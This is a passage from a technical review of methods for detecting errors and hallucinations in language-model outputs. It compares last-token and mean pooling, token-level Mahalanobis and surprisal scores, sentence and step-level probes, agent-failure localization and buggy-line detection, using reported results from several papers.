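Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in arithmetic problems of two to four steps. A program replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong number, such as one that was ten times too large or came from adding instead of multiplying. A probe then classified contexts as corrupted or clean. In five runs on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the last token gave AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.994 at the best layer, and the mean gave 0.980 to 0.997.

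Pooling matters much more at layer 0, before any attention. There the last token's AUROC is exactly 0.5, because its vector encodes only which token it is, and every prompt ends with the same token. One layer later it is about 0.4 higher, because attention has given the last token access to the wrong number. The mean already reaches about 0.91 at layer 0. The average there is close to a count of the words and digits in the prompt, so the probe has probably learned which numbers and units tend to appear in corrupted prompts. Goel and colleagues attribute the mean's score to tokens that come after the error, once the network has processed it, but that can't explain the score at layer 0, where the network hasn't processed anything yet.

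The signal in later layers reflects more than which numbers look suspicious. When Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC was always at least 0.916, even for answers that were off by one.

They also recomputed the mean and applied the probe after each token. In three corrupted examples, the score crossed the threshold when the wrong number entered the average and then stayed above it. In three clean examples, it settled below the threshold. These texts are too short to rule out dilution, since one of the models wrote only 18 tokens on average in response to a corrupted prompt. A long enough text could dilute the wrong number until the score fell back below the threshold. A novelty score would also have no labels to identify which direction to measure.

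Goel and colleagues still use the last token by default because it shows what the model has computed by a particular point, while averaging spreads the signal over many positions. This is a reason to prefer the last token for studying how information moves through a model, but it doesn't imply that the last token detects more errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report the mean instead because it did slightly better.

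Their set-up also favors the last token. The next step of the problem uses the corrupted number, so the model needs it to write its reply, and it appears only a short distance back. These conditions may also hold within a single step of a longer output, but they are much less likely to hold for an error on the third page of a proof whose last page relies on other results.

Even when the last token's vector contains evidence of an error, it may not show whether the error affected the final answer. Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict which planted errors would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, and the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53, close to chance. These figures are uncertain because the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, which left few correct answers for an error to change. But another comparison is consistent with them. Switching on extended reasoning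 in Qwen3-4B cut its accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the last-token AUROC for detecting the corruption fell only from 0.990 to 0.989.

None of these experiments plants one error early in a long output and measures how much of it reaches the final vector. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that certain different inputs can produce final-token vectors that are arbitrarily close together, and that a model can lose sensitivity to particular tokens. Their results show that this loss is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary proofs or programs.

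Ding and colleagues extend this analysis to compare the two summaries. Let $A_{ji}$ be the share of influence on token $j$ that comes from input token $i$ after all layers, so that the shares for each $j$ add up to 1. A small change in input token $i$ can then move each summary by at most

$$\text{last token: } K A_{Ti} \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } \frac{K}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_{ji}$$

times the size of the change, where $K$ depends on the model's depth. They argue that the mean is safer because it collects the influence of token $i$ on every later token, while the last-token summary depends on a single entry that can shrink quickly in deep models.

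The formulas support this less than they seem to, because both limits equal $K/T$ when averaged over all input positions, so neither summary is more sensitive overall. The choice of summary only changes how the allowed sensitivity is divided among positions. For an error at the last token, the limit is $T$ times smaller for the mean than for the last-token summary. An early error may show up more in the mean, because many later tokens can pick it up. Ding and colleagues also cite an extreme case in which all influence moves towards the first token. The sums for the other tokens then vanish as well, so the mean loses those tokens too.

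Both limits are upper bounds, and the actual movement may be far smaller. The derivation also holds the attention weights fixed. If a later line contradicts the wrong step, attention may shift towards that step, and the final vector could then change by more than the formula allows.

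## Scoring every token against normal text

Instead of pooling first, one can give each hidden state its own novelty score and combine the scores afterwards. A wrong line can then score high even if it doesn't change the vector of the whole output.

### Mahalanobis distances for single tokens

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) built such a score from the Mahalanobis distance in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They had the model answer a set of training prompts and used the tokens of its good answers as the reference set. They didn't use the model's own training data because such data are rarely public and the model may perform badly on parts of them. On short questions, arithmetic and multiple choice, an answer counted as good if it matched the correct one exactly. On the other tasks, it had to score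 above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

For each layer, they compute the centre and covariance of the kept hidden states, then measure the squared Mahalanobis distance of each token in a new output from that centre. They average these distances over the tokens to get one number per layer. In a relative version, they first subtract each token's distance to a second centre, fitted to the model's answers to prompts from a general background collection. Ren and colleagues made the same correction for whole texts.

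The best layer varies from task to task, so a regression combines the distances from all layers. Vazhentsev and colleagues split the graded answers into two parts and fit the centres and covariances on the first. For each answer in the second part, they compute the average distance at every layer and reduce these correlated averages to ten components. They fit a linear regression to predict answer quality from the components, then refit the centres and covariances on all the graded answers. Some variants also give the regression the probability the model assigned to its whole answer.

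Only the "raw" variant needs no correctness labels, because it fits the centre to tokens from all the answers, correct or not. The standard variant needs labels to choose its reference tokens, and the regression needs them again as its target. One label per answer is enough, so nobody has to mark the wrong tokens. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes fuller use of similar labels by measuring a token's distance to tokens from incorrect answers as well as correct ones. A token close to those from incorrect answers is suspicious even if it isn't novel, so this method is closer to a probe than to a novelty score.

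Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their scores on eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They discarded the answers with the highest scores first and tracked the average quality of the rest. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

Distances between whole-answer vectors had ratios close to or below zero in most cases. The exception was GSM8k, a set of arithmetic problems, and even there the answer's probability worked better. Token-level distances beat whole-answer distances on every dataset except SamSum, a set of chat summaries, where all the distances performed alike. The paper plots this comparison without listing the values. Keeping only good answers in the reference set raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on the two datasets where it helped most, so some of the advantage comes from the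 labels.

The regression variants have exact figures. These are for Llama 3.1 8B, with the relative distance:

| Dataset | Probability of the answer | Regression on token distances | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions, AlignScore) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
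| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |

Vazhentsev and colleagues kept all of these answers short, with caps ranging from 3 tokens for multiple choice to 256 for arithmetic. Dilution can hardly explain why whole-answer distances failed on answers of 20 tokens or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of how much token-level scoring would help with a long proof. The gains also depend on having graded answers from the same kind of task. When the regression learned from the other datasets but not TruthfulQA, the combined score's performance there fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below that of the answer's probability alone.

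Their fact-checking test is closer to detecting a localized error, because the task is to identify false claims within a longer answer. On text from Mistral 7B, the regression on token distances had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.620 for the probability of the claim's words. Claim-conditioned probability did better, at 0.716. It compares the probability the model gave to words that agree with the one it wrote with the probability it gave to words that contradict it. Combining this measure with the token distances raised the AUROC to 0.750, so the distances seem to contain information that the probabilities lack, though they are weak alone.

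### An average of distances

The method still averages at the end, and a wrong token's distance has a weight of only $1/T$. But an average of distances keeps information that the distance of an average loses. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-\mu\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar z-\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-\bar z\rVert^2$$

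The first term on the right is the squared distance of the pooled vector. Mean pooling discards the second term, which is the scatter of the tokens around their own mean.

Accounting for the scatter of normal tokens solves the two-token example, in which normal tokens sit near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and odd ones near the other two corners. A Gaussian fitted to the normal tokens has a variance of about 2 along their diagonal and 0.01 across it. Scaled by these variances, the squared distance of a normal token averages 2. An odd token lies $\sqrt{2}$ off the diagonal, so its squared distance is about $2/0.01 = 200$. Averaging the token distances separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly, even though their pooled vectors were identical.

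The gain is smaller for an error that shifts 10 of 1,000 tokens by 5 in a space of 100 dimensions. An ordinary token's squared distance averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14.1. Over 1,000 independent tokens, the standard deviation of the average is 0.45. Each shifted token adds 25, so the average rises by $10 \times 25/1000 = 0.25$, or 0.56 standard deviations. The pooled vector's squared distance rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The AUROC is roughly 0.65 when scoring every token and 0.55 when scoring the pooled vector.

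If $k$ tokens are shifted and there are no topic differences, the average of distances rises by $\sqrt{T}/k$ times as many standard deviations as the distance of the average. Scoring tokens first is therefore better for an error that covers fewer than $\sqrt{T}$ tokens, about 32 here. For a foreign text, where $k = T$, pooling first is better by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$.

Token scores have a larger advantage when outputs differ in topic. If topic makes outputs differ by 0.2 in each of the 100 directions, an error still raises the average of distances by 0.34 standard deviations, but it raises the distance of the pooled vector by only 0.004. Topic moves all the tokens together, so it affects only the first term of the equation, while the error mostly adds to the scatter. Both figures assume that correct outputs all have the same underlying scatter, which real ones won't.

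Taking the maximum avoids the division by $T$, but it will usually miss a single wrong token. One shifted token scores $25/14.1 = 1.8$ standard deviations above the ordinary average, while the highest of 1,000 ordinary tokens scores about 3.5 above it, and higher still in longer outputs. With ten wrong tokens, noise has more chances to push one of them higher, and the AUROC reaches about 0.7 if the noise is independent. Even then, the highest-scoring token is an ordinary one in about half of the outputs that contain the error. Each wrong token is 5 standard deviations out along the error's own direction, but a novelty score has no labels to identify that direction.

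### Neighbours, probabilities and entropy

A single Gaussian is also a crude description of normal tokens. In the two-token example, its centre is $(0,0)$, so a token there gets a distance of zero even though no normal tokens are nearby. A nearest-neighbour score would catch this token because it measures the distance to the closest stored token, which here is about 14 times the noise. Cao and colleagues used this kind of score on restaurant reviews and grammatical mistakes.

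One drawback is storage, since a reference set of 3,000 outputs with 1,000 tokens each contains three million vectors, or about 25 gigabytes for one layer with 4,096 dimensions at two bytes per entry. *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (2025) describes nearest-neighbour language models, which already keep such a store. They pair the vector of each training context with the word that followed it and use the closest matches to help predict the next word. A reviewer could use the same store to find the normal passage that most resembles a suspicious token.

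Even the nearest stored token may be some distance from the token being scored. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measured the distances between context vectors in five model families and found a gap between zero and the smallest distances in all of them. A correct token in a new context can therefore have a clearly positive score, so the cut-off has to be based on the scores of other correct tokens.

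The reference set can also be the document the model was asked to summarize. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) scores each word of a summary by its smallest cosine distance to any token in the source. The average distance was significantly higher at the first word of an invented passage than at other positions. This makes sense if the later words follow naturally from the first, as a surname follows an invented first name. Averaging over the passage would then weaken the signal at the token where the model went wrong. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) evaluates detectors separately for each position in a false passage.

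Two other common scores use the model's predictions and need no reference set. Surprisal is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible tokens:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

If the model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and so is the surprisal of either name. If it gives one name 0.99 but writes the other, the entropy is only 0.06 but the surprisal is 4.6. Neither score detects an error the model makes confidently, but a Mahalanobis distance might if the context is unlike anything in the reference set.

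*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) turns the model's uncertainty into a distance. It measures how far a hidden state would have to move before the model preferred another token. For the preferred token $\hat c$ and a rival $c$, with output weights $w$ and offsets $b$, this is

$$\frac{(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^{\top}h + b_{\hat c}-b_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

A short distance means the model nearly chose something else. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025) instead generates several answers and flags tokens whose log-probability varies a lot between them, on the assumption that unstable predictions are unreliable. Generating several answers multiplies the compute required, which matters for long outputs.

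### Why correct tokens look novel

Names, numbers and formatting marks are less common than ordinary words, so they have little effect on the centre of a single Gaussian. Suppose 2% of the tokens in correct derivations are numbers, and their hidden states lie 6 units from those of ordinary words in one direction. A correct number then scores about 20 higher than an ordinary word, nearly as much as the 25 that a wrong token adds in the earlier example. In an output of 1,000 tokens, 20 correct numbers would score nearly as high as the 10 wrong tokens. If another correct output has 60 numbers because its subject is more computational, its average distance rises by about 0.8, more than three times the effect of the error.

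Names cause a similar problem for surprisal and entropy. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled 18,785 short units of text, such as a date, a name or a function word, in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. About 15% were false. Surprisal and entropy, computed from Llama 3 8B's probabilities, each had an AUROC of only 0.57. Even at the cut-off that best balanced misses against false alarms, only 18% of the units flagged by surprisal were false, compared with about 15% if units were flagged at random.

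A word's position in the sentence also skewed the scores. Surprisal tends to be higher for the first words of a sentence, where many continuations are possible, and lower towards the end. But 9% of the first six words in a sentence belonged to false units, compared with 36% of the last six. Surprisal therefore produced more false alarms early in sentences and missed more errors late in them.

A builder can reduce these false alarms by comparing each token with normal tokens of the same type. A number's score, for instance, becomes its distance from the centre of normal numbers, in units of their spread, which removes the 20-point difference between numbers and ordinary words. Rare types may have too few tokens to estimate their own covariance matrix, so the types can share one and differ only in their centres. The builder can treat position the same way, for instance with separate centres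 for the opening, body and last line of an output. A simpler option is to keep the original distance and replace each score with its percentile among normal tokens of the same type and position.

This correction also removes some real signals. If $p(h, c)$ is the probability density of a hidden state $h$ and its token type $c$ in normal text, then

$$-\log p(h, c) = -\log p(h \mid c) - \log p(c)$$

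Comparing within types keeps the first term on the right and drops the second, which measures how rare the type is. Dropping it does no harm when the token is a correct number. But an emoji in the middle of a proof may be normal for an emoji and strange only because it appears there, which the first term doesn't measure. Using $p(c \mid \text{context})$ in the second term would capture how unexpected the emoji is without penalizing every number.

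The Focus method, which Yeh and colleagues also tested, makes corrections of this kind to surprisal and entropy. It scores only keywords, adjusts probabilities for word rarity, and adds part of each earlier word's score to the scores of later words that attend to it. The rarity adjustment multiplies each word's probability by a weight that is higher for rarer words, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a rare name has probability 0.2 and weight 10, and a common word has probability 0.8 and weight 1, the name's adjusted probability is $2/2.8 = 0.71$, and its surprisal drops from 1.6 to 0.3.

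Focus had an AUROC of 0.78, but it made three changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It still flagged many correct names, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". All five methods did badly on biographies with few errors, where their best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were around 0.2 (1 is perfect). An output with a single wrong step is even harder.

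The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for rarity without defining any types. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the subtraction as separating what is new for the task from what is rare in general. A rare surname is far from both centres, so the subtraction cancels much of its distance. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests with Llama, the relative distance improved the regression's average rank among six variants from 4.75 to 3.69. When the regression also used the answer's probability, the two versions ranked almost equally, at 2.56 for the relative distance and 2.50 for the plain one.

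Such corrections don't help with an error that resembles normal text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that rest on a familiar association from those without one. Detectors had significantly lower AUROCs for the first kind in every relevant setting. A physicist credited with the wrong but closely related discovery is probably harder to catch than a made-up name.

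### Token detectors for long outputs

The most direct evidence on long outputs comes from detectors trained on labelled tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Llama models write long factual answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark invented names, dates and citations. They trained linear probes on the hidden states, as well as a stronger version that adds small trainable components (LoRA) to the model's layers. Each name or date got the score of its highest-scoring token. The table compares these probes with entropy and with token-level perplexity, which ranks tokens in the same order as surprisal.

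| Score | Long answers, 8B: AUROC | Long answers, 8B: errors caught at 10% false positives | Long answers, 70B: AUROC | Long answers, 70B: errors caught at 10% false positives | Trivia, 8B: AUROC | Trivia, 70B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
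| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Perplexity and entropy are much less useful on the long answers, so a token score that works on trivia may not work on a report. The probes do better, but a false-positive rate of 10% is high for this purpose. In an answer with 100 correct names and dates and one invented one, the detector would flag about ten correct items and still miss the invented one more than a quarter of the time. The labels are also imperfect, since a person agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that probes outperform entropy and perplexity on long factual texts from Qwen2.5 7B.

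Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to mark the wrong tokens in GPT-4o-mini's solutions to math problems (*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*). Several models labelled the training data, and GPT-5 and o3 labelled the test data. On a standard set of 500 problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector had a token-level F1 of 64.6 out of 100 in solutions with errors. It left 98.7% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged, so a correct solution of 1,000 tokens would still have about 13 flagged.

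The detector was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. Its F1 fell to 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming problems, and rose to 73.6 and 70.2 when Min and colleagues added programs to the training data. On mathematical solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored 41.4, and the extra data raised this only to 42.5, even though it included Gemini's own solutions. A novelty score doesn't need labelled errors, but it similarly depends on its reference set, and correct tokens from an unfamiliar model could look novel throughout.

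Some errors have no single wrong token. Obeso and colleagues give the case of a false relation between real people or things. If a text credits one scientist with another's discovery, for example, both names are real. A hidden state can still reflect the mismatch because it depends on the words before it, but it is unclear which token a person should label as wrong, so the natural unit to check is the whole claim.

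## Scoring steps, claims and lines of code

An output can state a false relation between two real names, even though neither name is wrong. Scoring a unit of several tokens gives that relation its own vector. This also helps when individual tokens are wrong, because averaging over a short unit cancels much of the noise without mixing in hundreds of correct tokens.

### A unit as long as the error

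Suppose again that an error shifts 10 consecutive tokens by 5 in the same direction, in 100 dimensions with a noise of 1 in each. Averaging exactly those ten tokens leaves the shift at 5 but cuts the noise to $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$. In units of that noise, the squared distance rises by $25 \times 10 = 250$. Its standard deviation among correct units is 14.1, so the wrong unit stands 17.7 standard deviations out. In general, if $m$ of the $L$ tokens in a unit have shifted by $\delta$ in $d$ dimensions, the unit stands out by

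$$\frac{m^2\delta^2}{L\sqrt{2d}}$$

| Unit | Tokens in the unit | Wrong tokens in it | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Half of the error | 5 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Exactly the error | 10 | 10 | 17.7 |
| A boundary through the middle | 10 | 5 | 4.4 |
| A long sentence | 30 | 10 | 5.9 |
| A paragraph | 100 | 10 | 1.8 |
| The whole output | 1,000 | 10 | 0.18 |

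Scoring single tokens and scoring whole paragraphs work equally badly, because a single token is too short to average out any noise and a paragraph adds 90 correct tokens to the wrong ones. If a 1,000-token output is split into 100 units of ten tokens, the highest-scoring correct unit is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The wrong unit scores far higher than that if its boundaries match those of the error.

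Much of the gain depends on the tokens shifting in a common direction. If each of the ten tokens moved by 5 in an unrelated direction, the shifts would mostly cancel and the unit would stand out by only 1.8 standard deviations. Scoring the tokens separately and averaging their distances over the unit would then work better, because the unit would stand out by 5.6 standard deviations regardless of the directions.

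Correct units also differ from one another by more than token noise. Topic differences between outputs do little harm at this scale. With the value of 0.2 assumed earlier, they reduce the 17.7 to 12.6, whereas they reduced the figure for the average over 1,000 tokens to only 0.004. But a definition, a calculation and a closing remark differ even within one proof, and averaging over a unit doesn't remove that difference. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the wrong unit stands out by about 5 instead of 17.7. With a standard deviation of 1, it stands out by 1.6. This variation partly averages out over a whole output, which contains both definitions and calculations, but not when the output is cut into units.

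### Where to cut

Most methods divide the output at boundaries it already has, such as the end of a sentence in a reasoning trace, a message in an agent's record or a line of code. Claims take more work because one sentence can contain several. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two claims, and a program has to separate them before scoring each one.

Existing boundaries are often in the wrong place. The full stop in "Fig. 3" can end a sentence early, an equation can run over three lines, and a single agent message can contain an entire program. In the example, a boundary through the middle of the error lowers the score from 17.7 to 4.4 standard deviations, and a unit three times too long lowers it to 5.9. Overlapping windows reduce this loss. If a ten-token window starts at every fifth token, at least one window always contains at least eight of the ten wrong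 tokens and scores at least 11.3. However, this doubles the number of scores, so it is more likely that some correct window will score high.

Uneven lengths cause a different problem because the average of a short unit is noisier and tends to lie further from the centre, even if the unit is correct. With token noise alone, a correct 5-token unit scored against a reference set of 20-token units would on average be 21 standard deviations out, more than the wrong step in the example. In code, a line containing only a closing bracket could then outrank a real bug. To avoid this, a builder can compare each unit with reference units of similar length, or adjust the expected noise to the number of tokens.

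### Pooling within a sentence

In practice, a narrower scope seems to help. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reason through multi-step questions, and treated each sentence as a step. The traces averaged between 18 and 32 sentences. Claude 4.5 marked the sentences that introduced something wrong or unsupported, and Lu and colleagues trained probes to predict these marks from one vector per sentence.

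Their preferred vector averages only the sentence's own tokens, with weights that rise until the last token counts 2.7 times as much as the first. The alternative averages every token from the start of the trace up to that point. The narrower average raised the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.878 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.810 to 0.867 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.904 to 0.933 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. For Llama, they also tried other ways of getting a vector from the sentence:

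| Input to the probe (Llama 3.1 8B) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of the whole trace so far | 0.823 |
| Weighted average of the sentence | 0.878 |
| Average weighted by surprisal | 0.866 |
| Maximum in each dimension | 0.862 |
| Last token of the sentence | 0.855 |
| Token with the lowest probability | 0.837 |
| Statistics of the token probabilities, no hidden states | 0.747 |

Every vector taken from inside the sentence, even that of a single token, did better than the average over the trace. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from restricting the scope to the sentence, however the probe pools within it.

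Lu and colleagues justify the rising weights by treating each hidden state as a running total, $h_j \approx h_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_j$, where $u_k$ is what token $k$ adds. A plain average over $L$ tokens then gives $u_k$ a weight of $1-(k-1)/L$. In a 20-token sentence, a wrong number at the 18th token gets a weight of 0.15, which their scheme raises to 0.22. By this argument, the last token's hidden state should work best, since it includes every $u_k$ in full. It did worse than the weighted average, perhaps because a single token is noisier or because its vector partly serves to predict the next sentence.

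Position still mattered after the trace was cut into sentences. For Llama, AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a trace to about 0.82 in the last third with every kind of pooling that Lu and colleagues compared by position. A late sentence has its own vector, but its tokens have attended to everything before it, so that vector also reflects a long and varied context.

The labels are imperfect because Claude had information about whether the final answer was correct when it marked the sentences, and because Lu and colleagues discarded traces whose marks broke their consistency rules, which may have removed difficult cases. People who reviewed a 5% sample of what remained agreed with over 96% of the marks. More importantly, the probes differ from novelty scoring because they learned from these marks which direction to measure. Dilution affects any score that starts from an average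 over the whole trace, so a narrower scope should help a novelty score too, but the gain could be quite different in size.

### The step where an agent failed

Each message or tool call in an agent's record is a step, so the boundaries between steps are clear. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method for finding the decisive step, which is the earliest step to introduce the error responsible for a run's failure. SOAP uses a separate open model to compute the hidden states, so it also works on records from proprietary agents.

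For each step, the open model reads the task, the earlier steps and the step itself, up to 8,192 tokens, and SOAP averages the hidden states over the step's own tokens. It collects these vectors from a reference set of failed runs and finds the 20 directions in which they are largest overall. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mainly describe ordinary steps. SOAP then selects a band $C$ of neighbouring directions $u_c$ and scores a step with vector $v$ by

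$$S(v) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\langle v, u_c\rangle^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a single direction, a step whose vector extends 10 units along it scores 0.01, and one that extends only 4 units scores 0.0625. A Mahalanobis distance would be high for a step with either too much or too little of a common component, while this score is high only for too little. SOAP finally adjusts the scores for errors that later steps inherit, and picks the highest-scoring step.

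The table shows how often several methods picked the right step, in per cent. Both benchmarks, Who&When and TraceElephant, contain failed runs from two agent systems, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. All the methods except ErrorProbe use hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B, and none of them received the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Use of step labels | Who&When, CaptainAgent | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
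|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | None | 12.1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| OAT | None | 16.7 | 10.1 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| StepFinder | Training | 15.9 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| Probe | Training | 43.9 | 20.7 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| ErrorProbe with GPT-5 | None | 49.2 | 16.1 | 26.4 | 20.3 |
| SOAP, last-token vectors | Tuning | 29.6 | 24.1 | 25.6 | 23.2 |
| SOAP, mean vectors | Tuning | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

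StepFinder is a classifier trained on failures with labelled steps, many of them synthetic. The probe is a simpler classifier that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trained on the few labelled runs they also used to tune SOAP. ErrorProbe diagnoses the run by prompting a language model, here GPT-5, in several stages. OAT learns how successful runs unfold and picks the step that departs most from its prediction, so it is the closest of these methods to an ordinary novelty score.

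These results set a modest baseline. Trained step checkers picked the wrong step in more than half of the runs on every benchmark, and so did a strong model that read the record. The results are also imprecise, because the test sets have only 29 to 63 runs, so a single run changes accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Average run length varies from 9 steps in the first column to 52 in the second. A shortlist is more likely to include the decisive step, which was among SOAP's five highest-scoring steps about half the time in the long Magentic-One runs from Who&When.

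Mean step vectors beat last-token vectors on three of the four sets and tied on the other. The gap is much wider than in the study by Lu and colleagues, where the last token was only slightly behind. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues suggest that a step's final token mostly reflects what comes next. A probe trained on many labelled sentences can learn to ignore that information, but SOAP has only a few settings to tune, so it can't correct for it as easily.

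SOAP depends on labels more than its description suggests. It needs no step labels to build the reference set, but it uses labels from a fifth of the runs to choose the layer, the band of directions and the settings for inherited errors. The choice of band mattered a lot on the CaptainAgent runs from Who&When. Before the adjustment for inherited errors, the selected band found 39.2% of decisive steps there, while using all 20 directions at the same layer found 12.2%, about the same as picking at random. On the Magentic-One runs, the figures were much closer, at 33.3% and 31.0%. A builder without labels wouldn't know in advance how much the choice of band would matter.

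The reference set may contribute less than it seems to. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced its directions with random ones and retuned the other settings, SOAP still found 33.3% of decisive steps in the CaptainAgent runs, versus 47.6% for the full method. They also tried reference sets from a different benchmark. A set of 50 successful runs gave 38.1% and a set of 50 failed runs gave 42.9%, so verified successes had no advantage here, although they are the more natural choice for a novelty score.

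Every run in these tests had failed, and SOAP only ranked the steps within each run. A review queue also contains successful runs, and a harmless step in one of those may score as high as the faulty step in a failed run. The study shows that step vectors can help a reviewer find the error in a failed output, but it doesn't test whether they help choose which outputs to review.

### Finding a buggy line

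A model can also learn to locate bugs in code from labels that mark only whether each program contains one. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained a small attention layer on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 11B to predict these labels. The layer takes a weighted average over the program's tokens, and the largest weights tend to fall on tokens that help distinguish buggy code. To locate the bug, they add up the weights within each line and pick the line with the highest total.

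Across eight collections of buggy Python, Java and C code, this method picked a buggy line 35.0% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random choice. Stein and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each program's last token and applied it to every token to score the lines, which gave 20.2%. LLMAO, a detector trained with line labels, reached only 12.6%, and they note that such labels are scarce and often wrong. Prompting GPT-4o gave 18.1%, but that model dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

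Like attention inside a model, these learned weights could in principle avoid dilution, but only if the layer can locate the faulty line. On one set of real Java bugs, every method that Stein and colleagues compared by length, including their own, was close to random for code of 60 lines or more. Their method did best on short programs with syntax errors, scoring 57.5% on Python snippets that averaged 9 lines. On 437 newer Java bugs, it picked a buggy line 24.6% of the time, against 16.6% for random choice.

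Attention weights are also indirect evidence, because they show which tokens contributed to the classifier's decision, and a token can contribute without being wrong. Stein and colleagues applied an earlier method to the same Llama model. This method trains a model to detect bugs, then uses the model's own attention to locate them. On that model, the method nearly always picked the first line and did worse than random. Adding up the weights in each line also favours long lines, because 20 tokens of average weight add up to ten times as much as two.

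A prompt can instead direct a model to one line at a time. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) hypothesizes that a model must focus its attention on a vulnerable line to locate it, and proposes checking every line in turn. In one example, a model recognized a flaw planted at line 70 when the prompt highlighted that line, and raised no false alarm when the prompt highlighted the same line in a clean version.

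Which line counts as buggy depends partly on the definition. Stein and colleagues assign a bug to a line if changing that line would remove the bug. If a program sets a divisor to zero on line 3 and divides by it on line 20, a programmer could fix the bug by changing either line. Most real bugs also involve several lines, so even a perfect score for each line would often identify only part of the problem.

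### Claims out of context

The vector of a sentence in a long answer depends on the text before it as well as the sentence itself. One way to remove that influence is to rewrite the sentence's claim as a separate statement and run it through the model alone. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tried this with answers citing identifiers from two security catalogues, one of attack techniques and one of software weaknesses. They counted an answer as wrong if any of its identifiers didn't exist.

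For each answer from Qwen2.5 7B, they first averaged the hidden states over all the identifiers. A probe trained on these averages had an AUROC of 0.944. Then they turned each identifier into a statement that it exists in the catalogue, computed a new vector for the statement, and trained the probe on labels for the statements. Scoring each answer by its highest-scoring statement raised the AUROC to 0.978.

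The experiment can't show that dilution was the cause, so it is weaker support for scoring claims separately than it looks. It changed the input text, the training labels and the rule for combining scores all at once. There was also little to dilute, because 8,664 answers yielded only 10,168 statements, or about 1.2 each, so in most answers the average over identifiers must already have covered a single identifier.

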